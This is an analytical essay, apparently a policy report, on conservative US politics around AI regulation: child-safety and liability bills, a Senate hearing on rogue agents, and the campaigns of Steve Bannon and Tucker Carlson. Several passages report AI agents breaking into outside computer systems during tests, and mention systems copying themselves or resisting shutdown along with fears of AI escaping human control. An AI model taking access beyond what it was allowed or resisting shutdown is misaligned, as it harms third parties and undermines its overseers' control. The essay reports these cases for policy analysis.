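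The free-speech objection is stronger against the ban on companions than against the rules on sexual content. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. That decision supports the GUARD Act's rules on sexual material more than its ban, which would also stop a 17-year-old from talking to a fictional character about history. The definition of a companion is also unclear in some cases. A general-purpose chatbot that consoles a teenager after a breakup engages with "emotional disclosures", but a court would have to decide whether it also simulates a relationship or emotional interaction. A cautious company might check every user's age, which would bring back much of what the committee took out.

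In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) criticizes age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas carried over from social media policy. Ambrose recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. Cruz's bill takes a similar approach, and his committee promotes it as a way to put parents, not Big Tech, in charge.

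Hawley's approach divides conservatives over who should decide for a child. He says Congress has a moral duty to set "bright-line rules". Parental controls do little for a child whose parents don't know about the app. A limit at age 13 is also easy to evade if a company accepts whatever age a child types in, so any rule that depends on age needs a way to verify it. But the sponsors could have kept the age checks and let parents consent for older teenagers. They have not explained why parents should have no say in whether a 17-year-old uses these chatbots.

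### How the AI LEAD Act would apply to a teenager's death

The GUARD Act leaves enforcement to government lawyers, but a second bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let victims and their families sue. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025, the same day as S. 2938. Their bill would treat AI systems as products, like cars or drugs, so that people could bring product liability claims when the systems cause harm. The law on such claims is unsettled, partly because chatbots produce words, which the First Amendment may protect.

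PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary on a legislative tracking site, lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable. The sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, cites cases in which chatbots contributed to the deaths of teenagers. One lawsuit of this kind is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. A family in the same position could use the four grounds as follows:

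- **Careless design.** The family could argue that a reasonably careful company would have made the chatbot drop its character and direct the boy to help as soon as he mentioned suicide.
- **Inadequate warnings.** They could argue that the company did not tell parents how dependent a child might become.
- **Broken promises.** If the company had stated that the app was safe for teenagers, the family could sue for breach of an express warranty.
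- **A defective and unreasonably dangerous product.** Here the argument would be about the chatbot itself, and the company could not escape simply by showing that it had been careful.

The family would also have to prove causation, which might be the hardest part. If they claim careless design, it must be a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning one close enough to the injury for the law to hold the company responsible. The company could point to the boy's mental health or trouble at home or school. The bill makes other cases easier, including those of children who survived, by counting emotional distress as harm, and even the "distortion of a person's behavior" if a reasonable person would find it highly offensive, according to Reason.

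Garcia got past the first obstacle without the bill. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, and the bill would give families the same starting point everywhere.

The bill would also limit contract terms that waive customers' right to sue. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that victims would have four years to sue and could sue over harm that occurred before the law existed. The firm warns that allowing suits over earlier harm may be unfair to companies that could not have known the rule. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that state laws would remain in force unless they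 conflicted with the federal one.

Reason objected to the compliance costs, as it had with S. 2938. Trial lawyers support the AI LEAD Act, which would bring them work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* includes an endorsement from their national association. In August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed the bill as introduced.

### The hearing on rogue AI agents

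By September 2026, several companies had disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems. On September 29, the day Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with AI executives, Hawley said he would introduce a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

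The next day Hawley held a hearing on the subject in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. He argued that AI agents are products, and that if a recklessly made one crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", as Roll Call reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI declined to attend. The company said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

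Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law offers some remedies. Victims could sue for injuries under state tort law, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. Ohm also saw a place for criminal law, but pointed out that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard that lawmakers wrote for human offenders. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while doing some other task, prosecutors may find no person who intended the break-in.

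Ohm therefore encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer was at fault. Under a rule of reasonable care, like the one in the AI LEAD Act, it would have to show that a careful developer would have prevented the attack. Under Hawley's proposal, it would have to prove recklessness, which usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The developer would hold much of the evidence for this. Hawley's proposal is easier on developers than Ohm's advice, and on this point easier than the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley had already sponsored with Durbin.

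Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended that developers preserve an agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, so that investigators can follow what it did and why. These records might provide evidence that an agent had behaved dangerously in earlier tests and that its developer had released it anyway.

The other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stayed closer to Trump's position. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and Ernst also praised AI's uses in law enforcement and the military. Ashley Moody of Florida, a partial exception, spoke about fraud and harm to children, then questioned the witnesses about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting. Democrats called for mandatory safety standards. A week later, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's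 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Why child protection drew more Republicans

A senator can support the GUARD Act without any view on whether AI might one day escape human control, because the harm to children has already happened and the victims' parents can describe it to a committee. "This isn't theoretical," Hawley told Fox News about the chatbots. In 2024, Cruz had used the word "theoretical" to dismiss existential dangers from AI.

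The bill also fits what conservatives already believed about technology companies and families. Hawley told the committee that "no amount of profit justifies" the destruction of families, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3. Most Republican senators had therefore already voted to restrict technology companies for children's sake, and could support a similar rule for chatbots without changing their position.

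The GUARD Act has little bearing on the race with China. A company could train the most powerful model in the world and still comply by keeping minors away from AI companions. In *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), published by his office, Moore, the House sponsor, said that an AI agenda should "innovate and break barriers" but must also protect children. The committee added a clause that forbids the attorney general to use the law to regulate the development or general operation of AI systems beyond its specific rules, which makes it easier for a Republican to support the act without supporting rules for frontier AI.

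Republican support for child-safety bills has so far shown little sign of extending to wider AI rules. Of the seven Republican sponsors of the GUARD Act, only Hawley and Blackburn have also sponsored S. 2938. Child-safety bills can even make wider rules less likely, because they let senators show concern about AI without opposing the president.

Liability is a more promising way than testing to connect concerns about companion chatbots with concerns about hacking agents. Hawley describes both as products whose makers should pay for the damage, and conservatives who accept that principle for a grieving family may find it hard to reject for a hacked hospital. Liability also needs no new federal agency, which removes one of the right's main objections to S. 2938. But lawsuits mostly follow harm, while testing is meant to find dangers before release, and Republicans who support liability bills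 could still oppose mandatory tests.

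## Steve Bannon's campaign against superintelligence and the technology companies

Steve Bannon wants stricter limits on AI than Hawley does. He wants the government to approve powerful models before release, which Hawley's testing bill would not require, and he has called for a ban on building superintelligence. He holds no office and campaigns mainly through "War Room", the political program he hosts, and through open letters and public events.

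### "War Room" before the 2024 campaign

By February 26, 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bannon was on the air attacking transhumanism, the aim of altering or surpassing human beings through technology. According to *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, an article by the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, he claimed that transhumanists care about nobody's religion because they want only eternal life, and that Trump's own supporters were unknowingly paying for their research. His complaint at the time was mostly about biotechnology, and Media Matters connected it with his attacks on COVID-19 vaccines.

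Joe Allen, the program's transhumanism editor, is its specialist on the subject. Allen studied cognitive science and human evolution, as they relate to religion, at Boston University and has worked as a rigger on concert tours and cage fights, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. His book *Dark Aeon* came out in 2023. In Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*, he defines transhumanism as the quest "to use science and technology to go beyond the human". That definition covers gene editing, brain implants and superintelligence, so the program could move from attacking vaccine makers to attacking AI companies without changing its basic argument.

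Allen and Bannon also criticized Elon Musk. In two broadcasts described in Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!*, Allen portrayed Musk as a Trojan horse with an army of robots inside. Transhumanists took Allen seriously enough to debate him. The *Philosophy* page of Humanity+, an organization that promotes transhumanism, lists him in a debate with the philosopher Max More and the AI ethicist Nell Watson.

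Bannon is therefore not a former supporter of deregulation, but he is not quite a holdout like Hawley either. Hawley had proposed a licensing law by 2023, while Bannon and Allen were making a moral and religious case against the technology's aims. Bannon's best-known demands for federal limits date from October 2025 and later.

### Bannon's argument

Bannon argues that a few technology companies are gaining power over the state, that their AI will destroy working-class jobs, that superintelligence would end human control, and that Republicans will lose elections by allying with the men responsible. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

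Bannon explained his claim about power to Jon Stokes, a co-founder of an AI company, in an interview days after a conservative conference in December 2025. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, Stokes quotes him asking "Who controls the country?" and whether the "tech bros" or the American people will "run the deal". There is good evidence that technology companies have unusual access to Trump. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that Trump answers his texts at any hour. Axios also reported that technology companies had received partial relief from tariffs and that Trump had helped to broker AI deals abroad. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that technology billionaires changed a presidential decision in May 2026. But this access does not establish control, because Trump had his own reasons to want fast growth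 and a lead over China, and the companies may often have been pushing him toward what he already wanted.

Much of the rest of this claim depends on suspicion of particular people. According to New Lines Magazine, Bannon has said that Musk's ideology would take society "back a millennium to feudalism" and that Musk wants to create a "Homo sapiens 2.0". Musk has spoken of a "symbiosis" with AI, but his hopes are poor evidence of what the whole industry intends. Bannon also said of the technology executives in the Republican Party that "they're all lefties", which is hard to reconcile with the money that Musk and Andreessen gave to elect Trump. Stokes objects that populists treat Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel as a single group, when several of them are bitter enemies and two consider themselves opponents of Big Tech. Their rivalry makes a joint takeover of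 the state less likely, though any one of them might still have too much power.

Bannon can quote the technology companies on job losses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Altman has said that customer service workers will lose their jobs to AI, and the software company Salesforce has already cut 4,000 support staff. Stokes says his company no longer hires junior programmers.

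Stokes nevertheless discounts the executives' forecasts, because investors place a high value on a company that might replace all human labor. He blames many of the layoffs so far on overhiring when interest rates were near zero. He also doubted that AI could work reliably without close supervision, but the stronger models released during 2026 have weakened that objection. The White House answers that AI will make workers more productive and that building data centers will create jobs in construction, manufacturing and energy.

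Another weakness in Bannon's claim about jobs is that most of these predictions concern office workers, while his movement grew out of anger over lost factory jobs. Axios attributed manufacturing job losses in late 2025 to Trump's tariffs. Customer service is the clearest case so far of AI threatening the kind of worker Bannon says he speaks for.

His case against superintelligence is partly religious. "We are summoning the demon," he told Stokes, using a metaphor from Musk in 2014. Bannon believes that human beings bear the image of God and that engineers who try to make a new kind of mind are putting themselves in God's place. He also makes the practical argument that nobody could reverse the result, saying, "You can't unwind this."

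Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two atheists, reach a similar conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to improve its own code would keep doing so until it far surpassed its makers, and then probably kill humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Stokes, a Christian who does not expect superintelligence, compares the talk of demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire.

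Events in 2026 gave Bannon better evidence than he had when he spoke to Stokes. AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests, and in September leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. The break-ins show that developers can lose control of existing systems, but whether anyone could control a superintelligence is still a matter of prediction.

Bannon responded to the companies' new caution by saying that "the Oligarchs" have finally had to admit that they lied about the dangers from the beginning (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). This accusation does not fit the record well, since Altman, Amodei and Musk had all warned publicly about advanced AI for years. Stokes and Senator Ted Cruz have made nearly the opposite accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the dangers for their own advantage.

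Bannon argues that catering to Big Tech is an electoral trap for Trump. He told Axios that the "broligarchs" are so disliked that they "actually unite the populist left and right", and that they would be the first to desert when the midterm campaign turned ugly. Polls showed deep public concern about AI, and Musk spent $21 million in a failed attempt to defeat a liberal candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in April 2025. But Musk was running Trump's cuts to the federal government at the time, so voters had reasons to dislike him that had nothing to do with AI. The Republican defeat in the 2026 midterms fits Bannon's forecast, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the result does not confirm his explanation.

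### A ban on superintelligence and government approval of models

Bannon signed a short public statement on October 22, 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported development and there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The other signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement named no agency or penalty and no way to measure consensus, so people with very different ideas about government could sign it.

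In March 2026 Bannon joined progressives, labor unions and faith groups in backing a longer document. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, which its supporters settled at a meeting in New Orleans in January. One of them repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence. Others would:

- require an off-switch for powerful AI systems
- forbid designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself on its own or resist being shut down
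- deny AI companies government bailouts, and AI systems legal personhood
- require tests of chatbots before release, to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts
- create criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm

Signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The Declaration avoids the questions most likely to divide signers. It does not mention China, and its principle that everyone should share in AI's benefits does not specify whether this would happen through taxes, wages or something else.

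Bannon made his most specific demand in May 2026, when he and more than 60 other Trump supporters sent the president a letter asking him to make national security reviews of AI models compulsory. Several large companies had just agreed to give the government early access to their models for such reviews. Humans First, a conservative group led by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organized the letter. About three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes the signers' complaint that "unelected elites" were experimenting on the public "without safeguards or accountability".

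"We must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His proposal is the "FDA for AI models" that critics of Hawley's testing program feared. Axios reported that even administration officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, spoke one after the other at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) puts the attendance at several hundred. The advance list of speakers also included Senator Marsha Blackburn, Representative Greg Casar of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the archbishop of San Francisco, union leaders, and Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears, was also due to speak.

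Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of the technology companies, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to use a summit with President Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He wanted China to get no American technology and no American chips, whether sold legally or smuggled.

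Both men were answering Republican leaders' most common objection. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said days earlier that the United States could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake it, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026). A treaty would meet this objection by stopping both countries at once, if each could verify what the other was doing. A quarantine would not need Beijing's consent, but it might make the Chinese government less willing to accept limits itself. It would also have to slow Chinese AI, and Huang argues that existing restrictions have not, though Nvidia would profit from selling chips there. If he is right, the United States could lose its lead by slowing down, even with a quarantine in place.

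Bannon wanted the quarantine of China in place before the government turned to domestic AI rules. That sequence suits a nationalist audience, but it also gives opponents of regulation a reason to wait, since they can always say China is not yet fully cut off.

He also differed from Sanders on who should act. Sanders and Casar were preparing a bill, but Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." His plan therefore depended on Trump, who had told reporters two days earlier that "negative forces" were raising the dangers of AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

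### Who organized the alliance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, organized the Assembly at which Bannon spoke. It had also organized the October 2025 statement and helped to coordinate the Declaration. Neither Axios nor NPR reported who paid for the event. The institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* links to its March 2026 announcement of a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation. Some of the institute's money came from technology fortunes. Musk, a frequent target of Bannon's attacks, gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a much larger donation in 2021.

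There is some reason to suspect that such alliances are manufactured. A single organization with a settled view of AI risk recruited famous people from the left and the right, and their variety made its cause look like a broad popular movement. The overlap extends to groups that present themselves as conservative. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the Humans First letter was signed by Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another group critical of the industry.

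The Future of Life Institute also publishes the polls it cites as proof of public support. It reported that more than eight in ten of the 1,004 likely voters in its February 2026 poll favored human oversight when choosing between pairs of opposing statements about AI. This format can overstate support because people may pick the more humane-sounding statement without considering the tradeoffs.

Republicans also have a partisan reason for suspicion. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi before the Assembly that she hoped Democratic politicians would promise to treat safety as seriously as innovation, and that the promise would help them in the election.

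The organizers answer that they built the coalition to represent people outside the industry. Emilia Javorsky of the institute said they deliberately left out technology leaders such as Altman and Musk and instead invited unions, religious groups and civic organizations, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. More than 40 organizations endorsed the Declaration. In Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said the Declaration was meant to turn AI away from a "race to replace" people and toward its "incredible opportunities".

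Bannon's history answers the charge better, at least in his case. He was denouncing transhumanists on the air more than four years before he signed the institute's statement on superintelligence, so the institute gave him partners and publicity for a view he already held. His public disagreement with Sanders about China also suggests that they were not following a common script. But the alliance could be sincere and still be small, and a gathering of a few hundred people in a Washington hall is weak evidence of how many voters would follow them.

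### Bannon's influence

Axios describes "War Room" as one of the most influential podcasts in Trump's movement, but it does not trace any decision by the White House or Congress to the program. Bannon did put the subject before Trump's supporters from 2021 onward and give Allen a platform. "War Room" also helped different opponents of the tech right hear about one another. In January 2026, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell of the Daily Signal described on the program the conservative camps that had united against faster AI development. Bannon called the dispute "by far the most vicious" fight he had seen in Washington (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

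His record on policy is weaker. Trump backed away from an AI order in the same week that Bannon and the other signers of the Humans First letter asked for a strict one. Congress refused twice in 2025 to override state AI laws, which populists welcomed. But governors and Democrats also opposed the override, and there is no way to tell how many votes, if any, Bannon changed.

Bannon has shown that a prominent Trump ally can keep up this dissent after the president objects. In early 2025 his attacks on Musk became so fierce that Trump asked him to stop, according to New Lines Magazine. By December he was again attacking the administration's alliance with the "technocratic elite", in public and in private. Elected Republicans may find this harder. Unlike a broadcaster, who can gain listeners by attacking billionaires, a member of Congress who does so may lose Trump's endorsement and face a well-funded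 primary opponent.

After the Republicans' heavy losses in November 2026, Bannon warned the party of an "internal civil war". *Steve Bannon warnt Republikaner vor «internem Bürgerkrieg»* (Manser, 2026), an article for the Swiss news site Watson, presents the warning as part of a struggle over who will inherit Trump's movement. Such a struggle would involve much more than AI, and Bannon would have few allies in office on that issue. Blackburn was the only Republican officeholder Curi named among the Assembly's speakers, and the testing program she has sponsored stops short of the government approval Bannon wants.

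## Tucker Carlson and the divided conservative media

Tucker Carlson was warning conservatives about AI before the 2024 election, but unlike Bannon, he has no legislative agenda on it. Carlson became famous as a Fox News host and now runs his own video podcast. At first he mainly feared that AI would escape human control. Later he worried more about governments and companies using it to monitor and replace people. Other conservative broadcasters disagree with him and with each other, sometimes on the same show.

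### From Joe Rogan's podcast to Sam Altman

In April 2024 Carlson discussed AI with Joe Rogan, who hosts one of the most popular podcasts in the country. Rogan suggested that AI might become a god. Carlson answered that something people had made could not be a god, though people would worship it. He thought AI would probably "get away from us" and control its makers, according to All Israel News. If it was bad for people, he said, "we should strangle it in its crib, right now". He also suggested using nuclear weapons on the data centers. When Rogan laughed, Carlson replied, "No, I'm serious" (Mediaite, *Tucker Carlson Completely Dismisses Darwin's Theory of Evolution, Citing 'No Evidence'*).

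Carlson warned about losing control of AI three months before the Republican platform condemned Biden's AI order, so his alarm did not come from a break with the party's case for deregulation. The only remedy he offered was to destroy the machines, and no legislator could have drafted a bill from that.

Carlson's interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared on September 10, 2025. Carlson spent much of it asking who decides what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Altman said that the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and published its rules in a document called the "model spec", and that people should hold him responsible for the result. The American Spectator's *The Digital Crucifixion of Christianity* objected that Altman had not mentioned religion in his answer, though later in the interview he named his own religion as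 one source of his morals.

Carlson called AI "very clearly a religion", because people look to it for guidance and assume it is more powerful than they are. He argued that a religion has a catechism anyone can read, while a chatbot guides people "in a kind of stealthy way" toward conclusions they may not notice. He wanted the companies to state their moral positions openly. Altman pointed out that OpenAI already does part of this in a document, but it only describes how the company wants the model to behave. Altman admitted that the model "may screw up", and outsiders would have to test it to find out how often.

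Carlson also thought it obvious that governments would use AI for totalitarian control. The only law proposed in the interview was Altman's "AI privilege", which would stop the government from obtaining people's conversations with a chatbot, much as it can't obtain what they tell a doctor or a lawyer. Carlson asked about subpoenas and the sale of data but did not take up the idea. He predicted "massive displacement" of workers and recalled that revolution and world wars had followed the last industrial revolution, but again suggested no remedy. His final worry was that convincing fakes would force everyone to prove their identity with biometrics, which would end privacy. That fear could put him at odds with Hawley, whose chatbot bill would require age checks that may involve an identity document.

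In the interview, Carlson insisted that someone had murdered a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of misusing copyrighted work. The San Francisco authorities had concluded that the man killed himself, and Altman said he believed them. Carlson said he was not accusing Altman. Allegations like this make it easier for critics to dismiss Carlson's better-founded questions.

On *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors, Carlson again emphasized government power. According to Rude Vulture's *Tucker Carlson Warns AI Will Eliminate Jobs*, he predicted that AI would eliminate many jobs within ten years and that governments would then use it to repress the population. He wanted protections for constitutional rights. But he also complained that "safety" was a vague word that social media companies had used to justify suppressing opinions, and that it now guided AI policy. Senator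 Ted Cruz makes nearly the same complaint. A listener could therefore share Carlson's fear of AI and still oppose a federal AI safety agency.

### The debate with Kevin O'Leary

On May 14, 2026, Carlson debated Kevin O'Leary, a *Shark Tank* investor who was planning a 9-gigawatt data center in Utah. In The Tucker Carlson Show's *DEBATE* (2026), they argued for two hours about jobs, surveillance, and whether AI justified using that much power. O'Leary defended the project as necessary to compete with China.

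Other conservative broadcasters were having the same argument that month. *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, from the liberal group Media Matters, lists a dozen critics and nine supporters, with the dates of their broadcasts. Media Matters chose the clips, so the list is a good guide to the arguments but does not show how common each view is.

Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, made the China argument concrete. He warned that China could use advanced AI to hack American banks and water plants, and concluded, "We don't have a choice." Matt Walsh of the Daily Wire, a conservative media company, asked on the day of the O'Leary debate what good it would do to win the race if the effort impoverished millions of people and gave officials and "Big Tech oligarchs" new surveillance tools. Walsh challenged an assumption that most Republican leaders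 leave unexamined, but he did not answer Bongino, since Americans could lose their jobs and privacy and still be even worse off if China led. Bongino's fear is a reason to build data centers somewhere in the United States, but it does not justify building this particular one or leaving the companies that use it without rules. If Carlson was right in 2024 that AI would escape its makers' control, building it first would be no advantage.

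The critics had a strong case about the scale of energy use. A 9-gigawatt center running continuously would use about 79 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice what all of Utah uses. Whether household bills would rise depends mostly on who supplies the power. Peter St. Onge, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, praised Trump for requiring AI companies to build their own generation. That would take much of the load off the public grid, though the companies would still compete with utilities for fuel and equipment. Ben Shapiro, also of the Daily Wire, responded to complaints about water by joking that the crop to worry about was almonds. But national comparisons are little help to people in a dry valley who want to know how a particular data center will be cooled.

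The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments about jobs. Brian Mudd, a guest host on Mark Levin's radio show, argued that news of layoffs at technology companies obscures hiring by the smaller firms that build data centers and install their cooling. Most of those crews leave when construction ends, while the AI running in the data centers could replace office workers anywhere in the country. Greg Gutfeld of Fox News predicted that AI would create as many jobs overall as it destroyed, but his evidence was a comparison with the automobile.

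Surveillance is a weaker reason to oppose a particular data center. On May 20 Carlson accused Trump of "encouraging more surveillance, more spying on Americans" and of promoting data centers to support it. But stopping the Utah project would do little for privacy, because an agency that wanted to watch Americans could rent computing power in another state. A legal limit on what agencies may collect would protect privacy more, as would the privilege that Altman proposed to Carlson eight months earlier.

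The remaining dispute was over how much say a data center's neighbors should have. On Rogan's podcast, the investor Marc Andreessen called a data center "the most benign thing you could ever build" and said that nobody would ever see the one in Utah. St. Onge said companies "have to learn how to bribe local towns". The podcaster Candace Owens told her listeners to "cause an uproar" if a company planned to build near them.

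O'Leary claimed on Fox Business that the Chinese government was fueling the protests. Fox News later apologized on the air and said there was "no evidence" for the claim. In *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers*, a feature for the conservative Washington Examiner, Rosen (2026) found unease among rural residents of Republican states as well as on the left. Media Matters now describes O'Leary's original 40,000-acre project as "formerly planned".

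### Carlson's break with Trump

Carlson had already turned against Trump by the time he blamed him for data centers. UnHerd (2026) reports that Carlson apologized in April 2026 for "misleading" his audience into voting for Trump, said in June that he would no longer vote Republican and promised in July to help build a third party. His main grievances, which did not include AI, were the war with Iran, Israel's influence on American policy and Trump's handling of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Axios' *Tucker Carlson unveils 10-point manifesto amid third-party speculation* (2026).

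AI was a minor subject in Carlson's manifesto as well. On August 5 he presented ten things that America should be, from "fair" to "united", in a video of about 90 minutes. He rejected an economy dominated by finance, weapons and surveillance systems, and he defined decency as putting people's needs before those of "systems, or machines, or abstract concepts", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tucker Carlson pitches 10-point vision for third-party movement* (2026). Axios reported that his only demand tied to AI was to halt immigration until the technology's effects became clearer. That might protect some American workers from competition for the remaining jobs, but it would not require anything of AI companies.

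Carlson feared AI before he quarreled with Trump. He was talking about blowing up data centers in 2024, when he still supported Trump. The quarrel may well explain whom he blames, since he directed his questions at Altman in 2025 but was accusing the president in May 2026, a month after his apology. Because Carlson no longer follows Trump's lead on anything, his case is weak evidence of whether conservative dissent on AI would last if Trump signaled against it. The White House dismissed him and his allies, who include former representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, as "mostly whiny turncoats".

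Later in August, Carlson made another program about data centers. On August 24, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Trump Says You're a Rube If You Don't Want a Data Center* that Trump was still doubling down on his support for data centers, even as his own party warned of a backlash.

### Beck, Kelly, Rogan and the Daily Wire

Glenn Beck, the co-founder of Blaze Media, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. In June 2026 he told listeners who simply opposed data centers, "I think you're wrong on that," and asked how they would feel about their grandchildren living under "an all-powerful AI that comes from China". The two positions are compatible if the new data centers run only ordinary AI. But developers also need large data centers to train the most powerful models, and Beck's fear of China is a reason to train them quickly. Fear of superintelligence can thus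 lead a conservative to support the construction that Carlson opposes.

Megyn Kelly, another former Fox host, has views closer to Carlson's. In May 2026 she said she was "very worried about AI" and that people were not talking enough about the "existential threat" it could pose to human life. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, came on The Megyn Kelly Show to discuss superintelligence and how AI companies make money. Kelly also expects AI to wipe out the livelihoods of today's workers and their children. In June she argued that the public "should have a piece of it", apparently meaning a share of the profits. That would help people who lose their jobs but would not make the technology safer.

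Hosts at The Daily Wire disagree about AI. Shapiro argues that it will lower prices by raising productivity, while Walsh doubts that the AI race is worth winning. Two co-hosts of the *PBD Podcast* disagreed about data centers in one episode. Tom Ellsworth said the centers "deserve the rap they're getting" for noise, water use and power problems, though he thought legislation could offset some of this. Adam Sosnick said that people living nearby "might have to put on some earmuffs", or move.

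Rogan doesn't fit either camp. He resisted some of Carlson's fears in 2024, and in 2025 he was appalled that a Republican bill would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. By May 2026 he was suggesting that AI could find all the fraud and waste in the federal budget. His position seems to depend partly on which use of AI he is discussing, and the same may be true of many of his listeners.

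### Fox News and the September warnings

In September 2026, after current and former employees of AI companies warned that the technology could endanger humanity, several Fox News hosts defended the industry. In *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI*, an analysis for the liberal magazine Salon, Tesfaye (2026) names Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain, and links their defense to the role of data centers in the coming midterms. A critic who watched 20 hours of the network that week wrote in the newsletter *Fox News* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) that defending the industry was an odd choice when polls showed that most Americans were worried about AI. Both sources are hostile to Fox, but conservative commentators were making the same defense in writing.

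Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, a column for the Fox News website, compared the television networks' reports of an AI apocalypse with earlier "panic" over global warming. Conservative readers, many of whom distrust climate scientists, can infer from the comparison which side they should be on, but it is not evidence about whether developers can control their models. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters, accused the "Elitist Media" of campaigning for regulatory capture.

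Andreessen and Cruz had used the capture argument in 2024. It was more plausible by September 2026 because leaders of large AI companies were asking for slower development, which might also have held back smaller rivals. But by then AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and those incidents were real whether or not the companies stood to benefit from regulation.

### Alarm without a bill

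Carlson and most of the other alarmed broadcasters have proposed little that Republican lawmakers could vote for. Kelly wants a public share in AI, Owens wants local protests, and Carlson's most concrete demand concerns immigration. A senator could satisfy many of their listeners by making data centers pay for their own power, without ever voting on testing frontier models.

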